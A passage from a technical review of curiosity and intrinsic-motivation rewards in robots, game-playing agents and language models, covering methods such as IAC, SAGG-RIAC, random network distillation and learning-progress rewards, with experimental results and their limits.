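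To choose an action, the robot samples possible actions, finds the region each would fall into, and takes the one whose region has shown the most progress lately. This rule assumes that recent progress will continue. Typically 35% of the time, the robot acts at random instead. IAC looks only one step ahead, so the robot never takes an action with little expected progress in order to reach one with more later. The researchers simplified it this way to keep the results easy to interpret.

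The regions deal with the problem of the leaf and the white wall. If a robot kept all its errors in a single list, it could earn a reward just by moving to an activity that was easier to predict, and it might end up constantly switching between activities. In IAC, $k$ counts only predictions within one region, so the robot compares its latest attempts at gripping an object with its earlier ones, however long it spent on other things in between.

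### A toy that responds to sound

The first test used a simulated robot with two wheels, in a room with a toy that responded to sound. At each step the robot set its wheel speeds and the pitch of a sound, then tried to predict its distance from the toy. A third of the pitches made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. Another third made the toy stop, and the distance then depended on the wheel speeds in a way the robot could learn. The remaining third made the toy move at random, so the robot could not learn to predict the distance.

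After 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the pitches that made the toy jump. It later moved on to those that made the toy stop, and it rarely used those that made the toy wander. Nobody had told the robot that pitch mattered more than the wheels, but it first divided the space by pitch, at 0.35, close to a true boundary at 0.34. The random actions were important because they supplied the records for the next division, in a part of the space that the robot was otherwise ignoring.

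Oudeyer and colleagues then measured how well the robot could predict the toy's distance for the pitches that made the toy stop, which they considered the interesting part. Over 100 repetitions, IAC reached its final accuracy about 2.6 times faster than random choice. In the run they plot, IAC's error levelled off at about 0.09 after 5,000 actions, and the random robot's at 0.096 after about 11,000. The random robot was ahead at first, because a third of its actions fell in the interesting part while IAC was still exploring the easy part. IAC overtook it only after about 3,000 actions.

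### The Playground Experiment

For the second test, the researchers put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash with its leg. Five numbers controlled its actions: two for the direction of its head, two for the strength and angle of a bash, and one for how deeply it crouched to bite. It couldn't walk. Its three yes-or-no sensors detected whether it saw a toy (the toys carried printed tags to make this easy), whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it.

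Each action took about a second, and the robot waited for everything to come to rest before acting again, so no action could change the conditions for a later one. The researchers chose this setup to make the world learnable in a reasonable time, but a run still took most of a day.

The robot did not know at first that a bite succeeds only when something is in front of it to bite. To detect a successful bash, it had to be looking at the toy it hit. Random actions almost never achieved either result. In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot began with random actions and then spent a while just moving its head. Next it bit in all directions, and then bashed in all directions, mostly at nothing. It went back to moving its head, but now kept its gaze around one of the toys, which went in and out of view. After that it repeatedly bit the toy it could bite, and finally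 it bashed the other one.

Several runs on the physical robot differed in detail but seemed to share this pattern. To find out how regular it was, the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a model to reproduce their effects, and ran IAC 200 times in the model. The full sequence, which appeared in 34% of these runs, began with a phase of looking, followed by misdirected biting before accurate biting and misdirected bashing before accurate bashing. Most runs fit the sequence if the looking phase was not required. Every run included a period of repeated successful biting, and 78% included a period of repeated successful bashing, though nobody had programmed either as a goal.

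The 34% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds for a progression from looking to biting to bashing, because the definition behind it did not require biting to come before bashing. Biting did come first in a large majority of runs, according to a separate measure. The design of the actions helps explain this order. Looking has two settings, biting adds a third, and bashing has four, so the robot practised its activities roughly in order of how many settings it had to master. The researchers designed those actions, and a different set might have produced a different order.

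### Choosing goals instead of actions

Counting settings also shows why IAC is hard to extend to more complicated bodies. Baranes and Oudeyer had a simulated arm with 15 joints learn to put its hand anywhere within reach. The arm learned less when a refined version of IAC chose the joint movements than when they were chosen at random. Many arrangements of the joints put the hand in the same place, so the arm could keep learning new ways to reach one spot, like a robot that learns ten ways to push a ball forward.

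Their alternative, SAGG-RIAC, has the robot choose where it wants its hand to go. *Constraining the Size Growth of the Task Space* (2011), which combines this method with human demonstrations, describes it as two levels of learning. The upper level picks goals where the robot's competence is improving most, and the lower level works out how to reach them. For the arm, the competence score was

$$C = -\frac{D(\text{goal}, \text{final position})}{D(\text{start}, \text{goal})}$$

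where $D$ is distance. A score of 0 means that the hand reached the goal, −0.5 that it covered half the distance, and −1 that it got no closer or moved away. The upper level responds to the size of the change in competence, whichever direction it takes, so the robot also returns to areas where it has been getting worse. The method can also count every position that the hand passes through as a goal achieved, which gives the robot something to build on even when it misses.

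The researchers compared SAGG-RIAC with random goals, random movements, and movements chosen for learning progress. The robot could set goals in an area more than nine times the size of the one it could reach, and they tested it on 100 reachable points after 200,000 small movements. SAGG-RIAC had significantly smaller errors than the other methods (p = 0.002). It still worked when the goal area was 100 times the size of the reachable one, because the robot learned which goals were out of reach, but at 400 times it did worse than random movements. A person therefore still had to set at least rough limits on the robot's goals.

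With SAGG-RIAC, a simulated four-legged robot learned to reach positions up to 7.5 units to the side, compared with 2.5 for the other methods, which rarely found the right combination of its 24 settings. The evidence from physical robots is weaker. Baranes and Oudeyer ran the method on a real arm with eight joints and cheap motors that were off by about 20% on each movement. A camera above the arm covered more than three times the area it could reach. After 57 goals, the robot was setting most of its goals within reach. This shows that it found the limits of its reach despite the motors' errors, but the researchers did not measure how accurately it learned to move.

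### Learning words and actions together

Later work by Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, starts from a different theory, active inference, in which an agent perceives and acts so as to reduce a quantity called free energy. Free energy is an upper limit on how surprising the agent finds its sensations. An agent that reduces it can still be curious because the free energy of an observation differs from the *expected* free energy of an action.

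For an observation, free energy has two parts. One is how far the observation shifts the robot's beliefs about its current situation, and the other is how badly those beliefs account for what it sensed. The robot trains its world model to reduce both. For an action, Tinker and colleagues define expected free energy as

$$G = -\eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\,\big] - r^{e} - \alpha\, H(\pi)$$

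Here $p(z)$ is the robot's belief about its situation $z$ before the observation, and $q(z)$ is its belief afterwards. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence between the two, $r^{e}$ is the extrinsic reward, and $H(\pi)$ measures how varied the robot's movements are. The weights $\eta$ and $\alpha$ set how much curiosity and variety count. Because of the minus signs, an action that lowers $G$ brings information, reward or variety.

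The divergence is therefore used to train both the robot's actions and its world model. The robot learns to act in ways that shift its beliefs, while the world model learns to make those shifts smaller, so a familiar experience stops being attractive. Active inference normally estimates $G$ for possible futures to choose an action. Tinker and colleagues instead calculate $G$ from what has just happened and train the robot with a standard reinforcement learning method. $-G$ is then the usual sum of extrinsic and intrinsic reward, plus a bonus for varied movement. Because the information gained is about the current situation, this robot too could in principle throw dice forever.

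The simulated robot resembled a small truck crane, with two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a camera of 16 by 16 pixels. In each trial it heard a command such as "push red pillar left". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes made 180 possible commands, of which the robot practised 60. It earned an extrinsic reward for doing what it was told. Whenever it completed any possible action, a simulated tutor named that action, even if it was not the one commanded.

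The researchers gave some robots no curiosity reward, some a reward for curiosity about sight, touch and the position of the arm, and some a reward that also covered the tutor's comments. Robots whose reward covered more succeeded more often on the 120 commands they had not practised. After 60,000 rounds of training, the success rate was 85.1% with the full curiosity reward and 41% with none (averages over ten robots).

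But robots without curiosity were still improving, and they reached 80.8% when the researchers trained them for 120,000 rounds. So curiosity roughly halved the training needed but was not essential to the result. Vocabulary size mattered at least as much. With only 48 possible commands, robots with full curiosity succeeded on 29% of the commands they hadn't practised, probably because they had encountered too few combinations to separate the meaning of a verb from that of a colour.

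The robots also made a mistake that children make when learning the past tense. Children often say "went" correctly at first, switch to "goed" when they pick up the rule, and later return to "went". Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands, so that "watch magenta pillar" required the robot to go near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine out of ten robots got better at these exceptions, then worse, then better again. None did so when the commands had their usual meanings. Final success on the exceptions ranged from 5% to 90%, so not every robot recovered fully. The robots only partly followed the expected order of learning simple actions before complex ones. They learned to push sideways late, but watching, approaching, pushing forward and touching the top of an object developed at similar speeds.

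### Physical robots in 2026

Recent robots can describe their goals in words. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, built a team of language-model agents that propose practice tasks for a robot, write programs to carry them out, and save the parts that work as reusable skills. The agents score each proposed task by multiplying two numbers:

$$\text{score} = \text{novelty} \times 4\bar{r}(1 - \bar{r})$$

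Novelty is high when the robot has rarely tried the task's combination of objects and skills, and $\bar{r}$ is the average past success rate of the skills the task needs. The second factor equals 1 at a success rate of 50%, drops to 0.36 at 90%, and is 0 for skills that always or never work. This factor is closer to the optimal-level theories of Dember, Earl and Berlyne than to learning progress. A skill that stopped improving at 50% would keep the highest score on it, and the robot would move on only because novelty fell.

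Zhang and colleagues gave the skills saved during 50 rounds of simulated play to an existing robot-programming agent and tested it on new tasks. It succeeded 32.3% of the time, compared with 24.7% after play with random tasks and 23.2% after no play, which is good evidence that the choice of practice tasks mattered. Replacing that agent with their own team of agents, without any play, raised success from 23.2% to 36.3%, so better checking and retrying helped more than play did. Combining the team with play raised success to 44.3%.

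They also tried the skills on a real robot arm, which had to pick up a cube and put one in a bowl. It succeeded in 31 of 80 trials with the skills and 24 of 80 without them. With so few trials, a gap of that size could easily be chance. All the play had taken place in simulation, and the physical test had no random-play group, so it doesn't show whether curiosity helped.

Another system, *tinyDSM* (2026), uses intrinsic motivation to decide which skill a very small physical robot should develop next. It tracks how evenly the robot divides its practice and how long it neglects any one skill. The paper compares six motivation settings in simulation, with ten runs of each. Researchers still do much of this work in simulation, probably because practice on a physical robot is slow, which is why Oudeyer and colleagues simulated their 200 reruns.

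No single intrinsic reward has turned out to be best. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared a range of them on movement, object handling and open-ended games, and judged each by how well the resulting world model supported later tasks. Curiosity combined with a model that reconstructs its observations did best overall, but the best pairing of reward and model varied between experiments. On visual tasks that combined several elements, agents adapted best when they tracked novelty both within the current episode and over their lifetime.

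### Does this amount to development?

Oudeyer and colleagues began with two features of infant development: it builds up gradually, and the child directs it. Their robot arguably shared the second feature, since nobody scheduled its lessons and it moved on when it stopped learning. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) objects that in such systems an engineered signal still defines what counts as developmental progress. This is true, but it may not distinguish the robot from infants, who may well have an inborn signal of their own. A more serious limitation is that the designers also fixed everything the AIBO could learn, so it had nothing new to explore once it had mastered its two toys.

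The comparison with infants is suggestive at best. Oudeyer and colleagues borrow Piaget's terms to describe the AIBO's run, in which the robot first bit at everything and then matched its biting to the right toy. They also speculate that a drive for learning progress could lead infants from imitating faces to moving their own limbs, then to interacting with people, and by about five months to handling objects. They tested none of this on infants, and they say that IAC is not a model of human development. Tinker and colleagues also caution that their robots learned from scratch, without the months of movement and social contact that come before a child's first words.

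It is harder to accept that the robot's skills gradually built on one another. An infant who can sit has a better chance of learning to stand, but learning to bite did not help the AIBO learn to bash, because its environment reset after every action. To show one skill leading to another, researchers need an environment where a robot can reach some outcomes only by first reaching others.

Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, ran an experiment with a physical humanoid robot whose arm could reach two joysticks. One joystick moved a second, toy-like robot, which could push a ball that set off lights and sounds. The humanoid had to learn to control its hand before it could use the joystick, and to use the joystick before it could move the ball. Of the 15 things it could track, eight were beyond its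 control, including two other robots that moved at random.

The robot chose an object on which it was making progress, set a goal for that object, and varied whichever past movement had come closest to the goal. The program left the movement unchanged up to the point where the object had started to move, so the robot didn't lose its hold on a tool while experimenting with what the tool could do. It also kept the results of failed attempts, so if the robot pushed a ball left while trying to push it right, it still learned how to push it left.

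Forestier and colleagues tested their methods on this robot, on a simulated arm and in a Minecraft scene. They report that agents free to explore every object learned to control a chosen object far more efficiently than agents that practised on that object alone. The agents' own order of practice also worked about as well as one that experts had designed. This is the best evidence here for calling the process development, because practice on other objects, an apparent detour, made the later skills possible. The designers still supplied the list of objects and the means of tracking them. *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018) had already begun to relax that requirement by having agents learn to represent their goals, partly from watching another agent.

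It is less clear how much learning progress contributed. Forestier and colleagues also tested a version that picked objects at random but was otherwise identical. It did surprisingly well, especially when the agent could learn to control every object.

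## Where have curiosity rewards helped learning software, and where have they failed?

Researchers can run far more trials in video games than on physical robots, because a program can play many copies of a game at once for the equivalent of years. The game's score also lets them measure success separately from the reward they are testing.

### Why random play fails

Reinforcement learning works well when an agent can often find rewards by acting at random. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards are rare. The player moves through rooms full of traps, collecting keys that open doors to other rooms. The first level has 24 rooms, and even with the best play, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, report that a random player finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first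 room once every few million. An agent that learns only from the score therefore has almost nothing to learn from. An intrinsic bonus is meant to address this sparse-reward problem by rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar things along the way.

Bellemare and colleagues tried this in 2016 with pseudo-counts, their estimate of how often the agent has seen something like the current screen. The bonus was

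$$r^{i} = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat{N} + 0.01}}$$

A screen unlike any seen before earned a curiosity reward of 0.5, and a screen with a pseudo-count of 100 earned 0.005. The counts came from a crude density model that used small greyscale images and ignored their order. Even so, within 50 million frames (about ten days of play at normal speed), the agent was regularly passing through 15 of the 24 rooms. By 100 million frames, one run consistently scored 6,600 points, at a time when most published agents averaged close to zero.

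The bonus also helped a second learning method, which the researchers ran on 60 Atari games. It reduced the number of games in which the method failed to do clearly better than random play from 15 to 10. The near-zero baseline for Montezuma's Revenge soon went out of date, though, because by 2018 ordinary learners with no exploration bonus could reach about 2,500 points.

### Predicting only what concerns the agent

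A count-based reward treats unfamiliar screens alike, including those that differ from familiar ones only in details the agent can't affect. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) tried to filter out such details in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. They wanted an agent to be curious about what it controls and what can affect it, such as a car someone else is driving, and to ignore leaves blowing in the background.

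Their curiosity module has two parts. The inverse model looks at two successive states and guesses which action the agent took between them. To do this it reduces each state to a short list of numbers, called features, and it has no reason to keep any detail that doesn't help identify the action. The forward model takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features. The reward is the forward model's error:

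$$r^{i} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the features of the next state, $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$ is the prediction of those features, and $\eta$ is a scaling factor. This is the ordinary prediction-error reward, computed on features instead of the raw picture. Blowing leaves don't help identify which button the agent pressed, so the features exclude them. The features may also exclude things that matter to the agent, such as another driver's car, because these may not help identify the agent's last action either.

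The main test was a Doom maze of nine rooms with a single reward, for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, it always succeeded with the curiosity module and never without it. Houthooft and colleagues' information-gain method succeeded 46% of the time, but it used a different learning algorithm, so the difference can't be attributed to the reward alone. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two of three runs. This shows that the module can work at that distance, but three runs are too few to estimate how often. A version that predicted raw pixels never succeeded from there.

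Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying sent it back to scenery it could already predict. It stopped at a pit that required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

### Playing without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018) then ran agents of this kind in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents saw neither the score nor any signal that a game had ended. Hiding the end-of-game signal matters because an agent that earns a point for every moment it stays alive can do well at some games, such as Breakout, without any curiosity.

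In Breakout the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The curious agents learned to do this although they got no reward for hitting bricks. As bricks disappear, the pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, while losing the last life brings back the original wall, which is easier to predict. Agents using features like those in Pathak's module outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using features from an untrained random network did so in 70%. Raw pixels worked badly in every environment, perhaps because small irrelevant details dominated the prediction errors.

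Beating random play takes little skill, and in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often leads to higher scores because designers arrange levels so that a player who makes progress keeps seeing new things. A cleaning robot would not have the help of such a design in an office. On Mario, a better learning algorithm and a hundred times more training took the agent through several levels, so the pit that stopped the earlier agent did not show a limit of curiosity itself.

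### Random network distillation

The random features had done so well that a simpler method was worth trying. In random network distillation (RND), researchers set the connections of a neural network at random and never train it. This target network turns each screen into a meaningless list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens that the agent sees. The bonus is the predictor's error:

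$$r^{i} = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the target's output for screen $x$ and $\hat{f}(x)$ is the predictor's. Networks do better on inputs like those they trained on, so a large error means that the screen is unfamiliar. Burda and colleagues first checked this on handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, and its error on another digit fell as they added more examples of that digit.

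They also let the agent's forecast of intrinsic reward continue past "game over" into the next game. A player attempting a tricky jump towards a suspected secret room will often die, but can simply start again. A forecast that stopped at death would make the attempt seem too risky. They couldn't do the same for the score, because an agent might then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose, and repeat. Their agent learns two value functions, one for each kind of reward, and adds them.

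With no access to the score, RND agents consistently found more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21. With both rewards, RND became the first method to beat the average human there without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Average scores on six games with sparse rewards were:

| Game | No bonus | Surprise bonus | RND bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
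| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

RND's curiosity bonus made a large difference in three of the six games. In Pitfall!, none of the agents found a positive reward. Most of the experiments used nearly two billion frames, equivalent to more than a year of continuous play. Scores in Montezuma's Revenge also varied a great deal between runs, because an early choice, such as turning left or right out of the first room, could determine the rest of the run. Repeating the best setting with ten runs instead of five changed the results substantially.

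### Noisy televisions, planned and accidental

The agent that scored 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge was caught by an unintended noisy TV at the border between two rooms. To stop programs from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the researchers had made the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the new one, so an agent at the border could not predict whether its next step would take it across. Wrong predictions produced large errors, which the agent was rewarded for, so it kept going back and forth between the rooms. Similar behaviour appeared in Pitfall! and Private Eye. RND avoids this problem because both rooms soon become familiar and the target network's output is never random. But RND still rewards novelty, so a screen of static might attract the agent until the predictor had learned to match the target on static in general.

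In 2017, Pathak and colleagues tested their curiosity module by replacing 40% of the agent's view of the Doom maze with white noise. The agent with the module still achieved a perfect score, while the version that predicted pixels did much worse than before. But the agent's actions did not affect the noise. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put a television in a 3D maze and let the agent control it. They found that an agent that causes the randomness itself can keep collecting curiosity rewards without making progress. The module probably doesn't filter out this kind of randomness. If pressing a button changes the channel, the new picture is evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the module's features will include it.

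Rewarding learning progress should keep an agent from being drawn to either kind of noise. Pathak and colleagues knew of no feasible way to measure learning progress in agents like theirs, and the RND paper likewise described such measures as too computationally demanding to scale up. In *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) used a much smaller problem so that they could compare 14 rewards thoroughly. Their agent had to estimate several numbers but could sample only one at a time. In the simplest version, one number was constant, one drifted slowly, and two were distractors that fluctuated around a fixed average. A sensible agent would soon spend most of its time sampling the drifting number. The team tested about 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings, running each 200 times.

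The most reliable combination was a simple reward for how much the learner's estimate changed, paired with a learner that adjusts its own learning rate. If the errors keep switching between positive and negative, the learner takes smaller steps. The reward is

$$r^{i} = \alpha\,\lvert \delta \rvert$$

where $\delta$ is the error and $\alpha$ is the current step size. On a distractor the errors stay large but $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, and so does the reward. Rewards that required the error to fall could do worse, because an agent that is keeping up with a drifting number is always learning and never improving. This is a real problem for learning progress outside the laboratory, where most things drift. The experiment had no places to move between, though, so it doesn't show that the same combination would find its way out of a maze.

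### Bonuses that run out

A novelty bonus is supposed to fade, but it can fade too soon. Suppose an agent passes a locked door, spends a long time exploring elsewhere, and then finds a key. By then the rooms between the key and the door are familiar and offer no bonus, so nothing leads the agent back. Burda and colleagues describe the bonuses as stepping stones that the agent has to learn to use before they disappear. They kept the predictor's rate of learning constant as they added parallel copies of the game, so that more experience didn't use up the bonus faster. With 1,024 copies and far more frames in total, the average score in Montezuma's Revenge rose to 10,070.

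A fading curiosity reward can also make an agent lose skills it has already learned. Pathak and colleagues took an agent that had learned on Mario's first level and ran it on the third, where it covered an average distance of 319. After it continued learning there with curiosity as its only reward, the average dropped to 97.5. The agent had reached a point it couldn't pass, and everything before that point had become predictable. This left it almost no reward to learn from, so its policy got worse. The researchers compared this to boredom.

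Saving promising states and returning to them before exploring further would deal with the locked door. This is easy in a simulator that can restore an earlier moment, but hard on a robot. Other researchers have worked on the bonus itself. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two serious drawbacks of RND, that its signal fades and that it depends on how the random network is set up. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses inconsistent bonuses by sampling the target's output from a normal distribution, which lets researchers analyse how the reward shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not be true of similar states.

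Rescaling the bonus whenever it gets small also has a drawback. Belikov points out that if a program measures novelty relative to the current batch of episodes, it magnifies the small differences between episodes as they become more alike. The agent can keep earning a substantial reward while its behavior becomes less varied.

### Exploring when it is time to act

Once an RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, passing between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. These moves earned no points and put the agent at risk of losing a life. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agent did this because dangerous situations are hard to reach and so stay rare in its experience, which keeps the curiosity reward for them high.

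The opposite error did more harm. The first level has six doors and four keys, each key works once, and the last room lies behind two of the doors. The agent therefore has to save two keys and pass up easier doors that would bring an immediate reward. RND agents rarely did so, because the bonus for saving keys was too small and too distant. This kind of curiosity reward helps an agent explore what happens when it touches an object, but it is much less useful for a plan whose rewards come many rooms later.

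To balance exploring and scoring, *Agent57* (2020) learns a family of policies, from very exploratory to purely score-seeking, and a controller that chooses which to use at each stage of training. It was the first program to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the Atari suite, including those in which RND had failed, so the suite had largely served its purpose as a test of whether a program can find rare rewards. But Agent57 needed an enormous amount of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports its scores after 90 billion frames, which is more than 45 years at normal speed, and compares them with those of a successor called MEME. After 200 million frames, MEME was already ahead in Bowling and Asteroids, but in Alien it had 41,049 points to Agent57's 252,890.

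### Camping on a toy

Agents can also get stuck on things other than noise. In a research agenda from September 2026, Belikov argues that every reward based on information has its own trap, which he calls "camping on a toy", and that a better formula probably won't remove it. In one of his examples, a robot with a notebook is rewarded for how well an observer could later work out what it did. It can earn the maximum reward by writing random symbols. Two agents that can exchange messages could become each other's toys by sending arbitrary messages and getting predictable replies.

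People who love computer games eventually stop to eat, and Belikov proposes to give artificial agents the same reason to stop. His agents would have an energy level $e$ that falls with every action and rises when they find food. Their movements would be

$$a_{\text{effective}} = m(e)\,a + \sigma(e)\,\epsilon$$

where $a$ is the intended action and $\epsilon$ is random noise. As energy runs down, $m(e)$ gets smaller and $\sigma(e)$ larger, so the agent becomes weak and clumsy. A clumsy agent has less control over what it senses next, and therefore less empowerment. An agent rewarded for empowerment would have a reason to look for food even though food earns no reward.

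The argument depends on which reward the agent has. An agent rewarded for prediction error might prefer to be exhausted, because its own limbs would then be hard to predict. Belikov also expects other agents to break up camps by competing for toys or making them less controllable, but he says they might instead divide the toys among themselves. He proposes testing all this in a predator–prey world that contains a controllable toy and a noisy TV, with a comparison condition in which energy has no effect on movement. He also outlines experiments on networks of agents that each have their own intrinsic reward, and on an agent that develops motor skills before it pursues goals. These experiments are only planned, so the case for energy limits rests on reasoning so far.

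### Curiosity in language models

Language models know a great deal before they take their first action, and they act by writing text, so there is no obvious list of states to count. Researchers have nevertheless added curiosity bonuses to their training. Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), a 2025 method for models that learn to reason by solving problems, gives a bonus for perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to its own response. The CDE paper reported a gain of about three points on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, over the same training without the bonus. MAGELLAN, mentioned earlier for its competence estimates, uses learning progress to decide what a language-model agent should practise. It infers progress on unfamiliar goals from progress on goals with similar meanings. In the MAGELLAN paper's comparison, it was the only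 method that let the agent master all of a large and changing set of goals.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (November 2026), Amayuelas, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues object to calling methods like CDE curious. A bonus for perplexity, which depends on the model's own writing, makes answers more varied. That may well be useful, but it teaches the model nothing about how the world responds. Their claim covers most current agents, which draw different samples from the same fixed model when they try several answers, search a tree of possible steps or look up documents.

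They would reserve the word "curious" for systems that meet four conditions. The agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions. It must improve those predictions during the current task from what it observes. It must choose actions partly to learn from the results. And it must retain what it learned after the observations have left its context window, the limited stretch of text a model can consider at once. Open-ended curiosity adds a fifth condition, that the agent decides for itself what to investigate. In their example of an agent studying a new material, an agent that merely explores thinks up many hypotheses and tests them in any order. A curious agent works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, then runs the experiment that best separates them.

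Several well-known systems fall short on this account. Voyager, a language-model agent, saves the programs it has written that worked, but never scores a prediction. The AI Scientist generates hypotheses and runs experiments on them, but within a framework that people supply. Three others come close. WorldLLM revises written theories of its environment as results come in, SENSEI trains a world model and explores where that model is uncertain, and AutoDiscovery rewards experiments that change a language model's beliefs. In WorldLLM, rewarding prediction error worked best, while rewarding learning progress worked less well because progress was hard to estimate.

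The most likely reply is that language models do learn during a task, because their predictions improve as the record of events in their context grows. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but answer that the agent still chooses its actions to complete the task and loses the improvement once the text leaves its context. One could also reply that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. It does, but normally between tasks, which is too late to affect what the agent investigates next.

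Their definition is narrower than the tradition it comes from. RND predicts a random network's output for the current screen, not how the game will respond to an action. The RND agent that first beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge would therefore fail the first condition, and so would an agent with pseudo-counts. Whether or not one accepts the definition, the paper adds a set of tests that researchers could run on any agent. One is to clear the context window but keep the agent's stored memory, check that its predictions are still accurate, and then erase the memory and check that they no longer are. Another is to offer two actions of equal value for the task and see whether the agent takes the more informative one, and whether that preference disappears when the curiosity signal is off. Existing benchmarks mostly score what an agent produces, so they can't show whether it would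 pass either test.

### Learning from the context

In June 2026, Elmoznino and colleagues tried to build an agent that chooses actions based on what a sequence model will learn from them. Such a model learns quickly, but its learning progress is hard to measure. The model would have to predict the same event twice, and in most environments the situation has changed before the second prediction.

Their solution is to work backwards. After an episode, the program hides one observation from the record and checks how much worse the model predicts everything that came later:

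$$r_t = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \Big[ \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'}) - \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t' \setminus t}) \Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability the model gives to an observation, $h_{t'}$ is the full record before time $t'$, and $h_{t' \setminus t}$ is the same record with observation $t$ hidden. An observation improves many later predictions if it taught the model something general, and none if it was noise. The method approximates information gain well only where the current state has no effect on the result of an action. Where it does have an effect, hiding where a robot was standing spoils the prediction of where it went, even if the robot learned nothing from standing there.

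The researchers tested it in three such settings, each with a noisy TV built in. In the first, the agent had to work out the shape of a surface by sampling points, and some squares of the surface gave noisy readings. The second was the code-breaking game Mastermind. In the noisy version, the game replaced any peg of one "evil" colour with a random one before scoring the guess, and the evil colour never appeared in the secret code. The third was a game of discovering how potions change stones, in which one kind of stone gave random results.

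Without noise, agents rewarded for surprise did about as well as any in Mastermind and the potion game. With noise, they did worse than random choice in all three settings. On the unknown surface, their knowledge got steadily worse during training while their reward went up. Agents with the new reward stayed effective throughout, and on the surface they matched agents trained directly on the final test. This is clear evidence that the method resists noise in small worlds that suit it. However, the sequence model was trained on records of random actions, so it may predict less accurately when an agent chooses its actions well and produces different records. The reward also can't be calculated until an episode ends, so an agent that runs continuously without separate episodes could not use the method in its current form. By Amayuelas and colleagues' standard, the method is a step towards acting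 in order to learn, but it does not address the problem of keeping what was learned.

### How much psychology is left?

Curiosity methods in machine learning have kept more of psychology's vocabulary than its theories. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) matches most of the methods it surveys in this area to surprise and incongruity, two of Berlyne's collative variables, and finds that these methods mostly measure prediction error. They have largely dropped his idea that curiosity peaks at a middle level of complexity. An agent using random network distillation (RND) gets a larger reward the stranger the screen is, with no point at which it becomes too strange. Nothing in the psychology of curiosity corresponds to copying a random network, and much of the success in Atari games came from normalising rewards and running many games in parallel.

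Psychology occasionally improved the engineering. The idea that a player's curiosity outlasts "game over" came from thinking about how people play, and agents based on it explored more rooms. MAGELLAN's use of learning progress also brings back something like the middle level. Berlyne would probably have classed the behavior that the Atari bonuses reward as diversive exploration, which he attributed to boredom. The agent that chooses an experiment to distinguish between two hypotheses about a material is much closer to what he meant by curiosity.

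## Why give an agent rewards that differ from the designer's goal?

The researchers who trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge wanted high scores, but they rewarded the agents for reaching unfamiliar screens. They chose these bonuses largely by intuition, and a bonus that helped an agent find new rooms could later keep it jumping over a skull. To work out when such a bonus is a good idea, we need to distinguish the score the designer uses to judge the agent from the reward the agent learns from. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the two as the same. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the example of a chess program whose designer cares only about winning. The program might win more games if it were also rewarded for taking the opponent's queen.

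### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of reward into a search problem. An agent $A$ lives through many lifetimes, each in an environment $E$ drawn at random from a distribution $P$. It learns from a reward function $r$, and a separate fitness function $F$ scores its whole history $h$. The best reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness:

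$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

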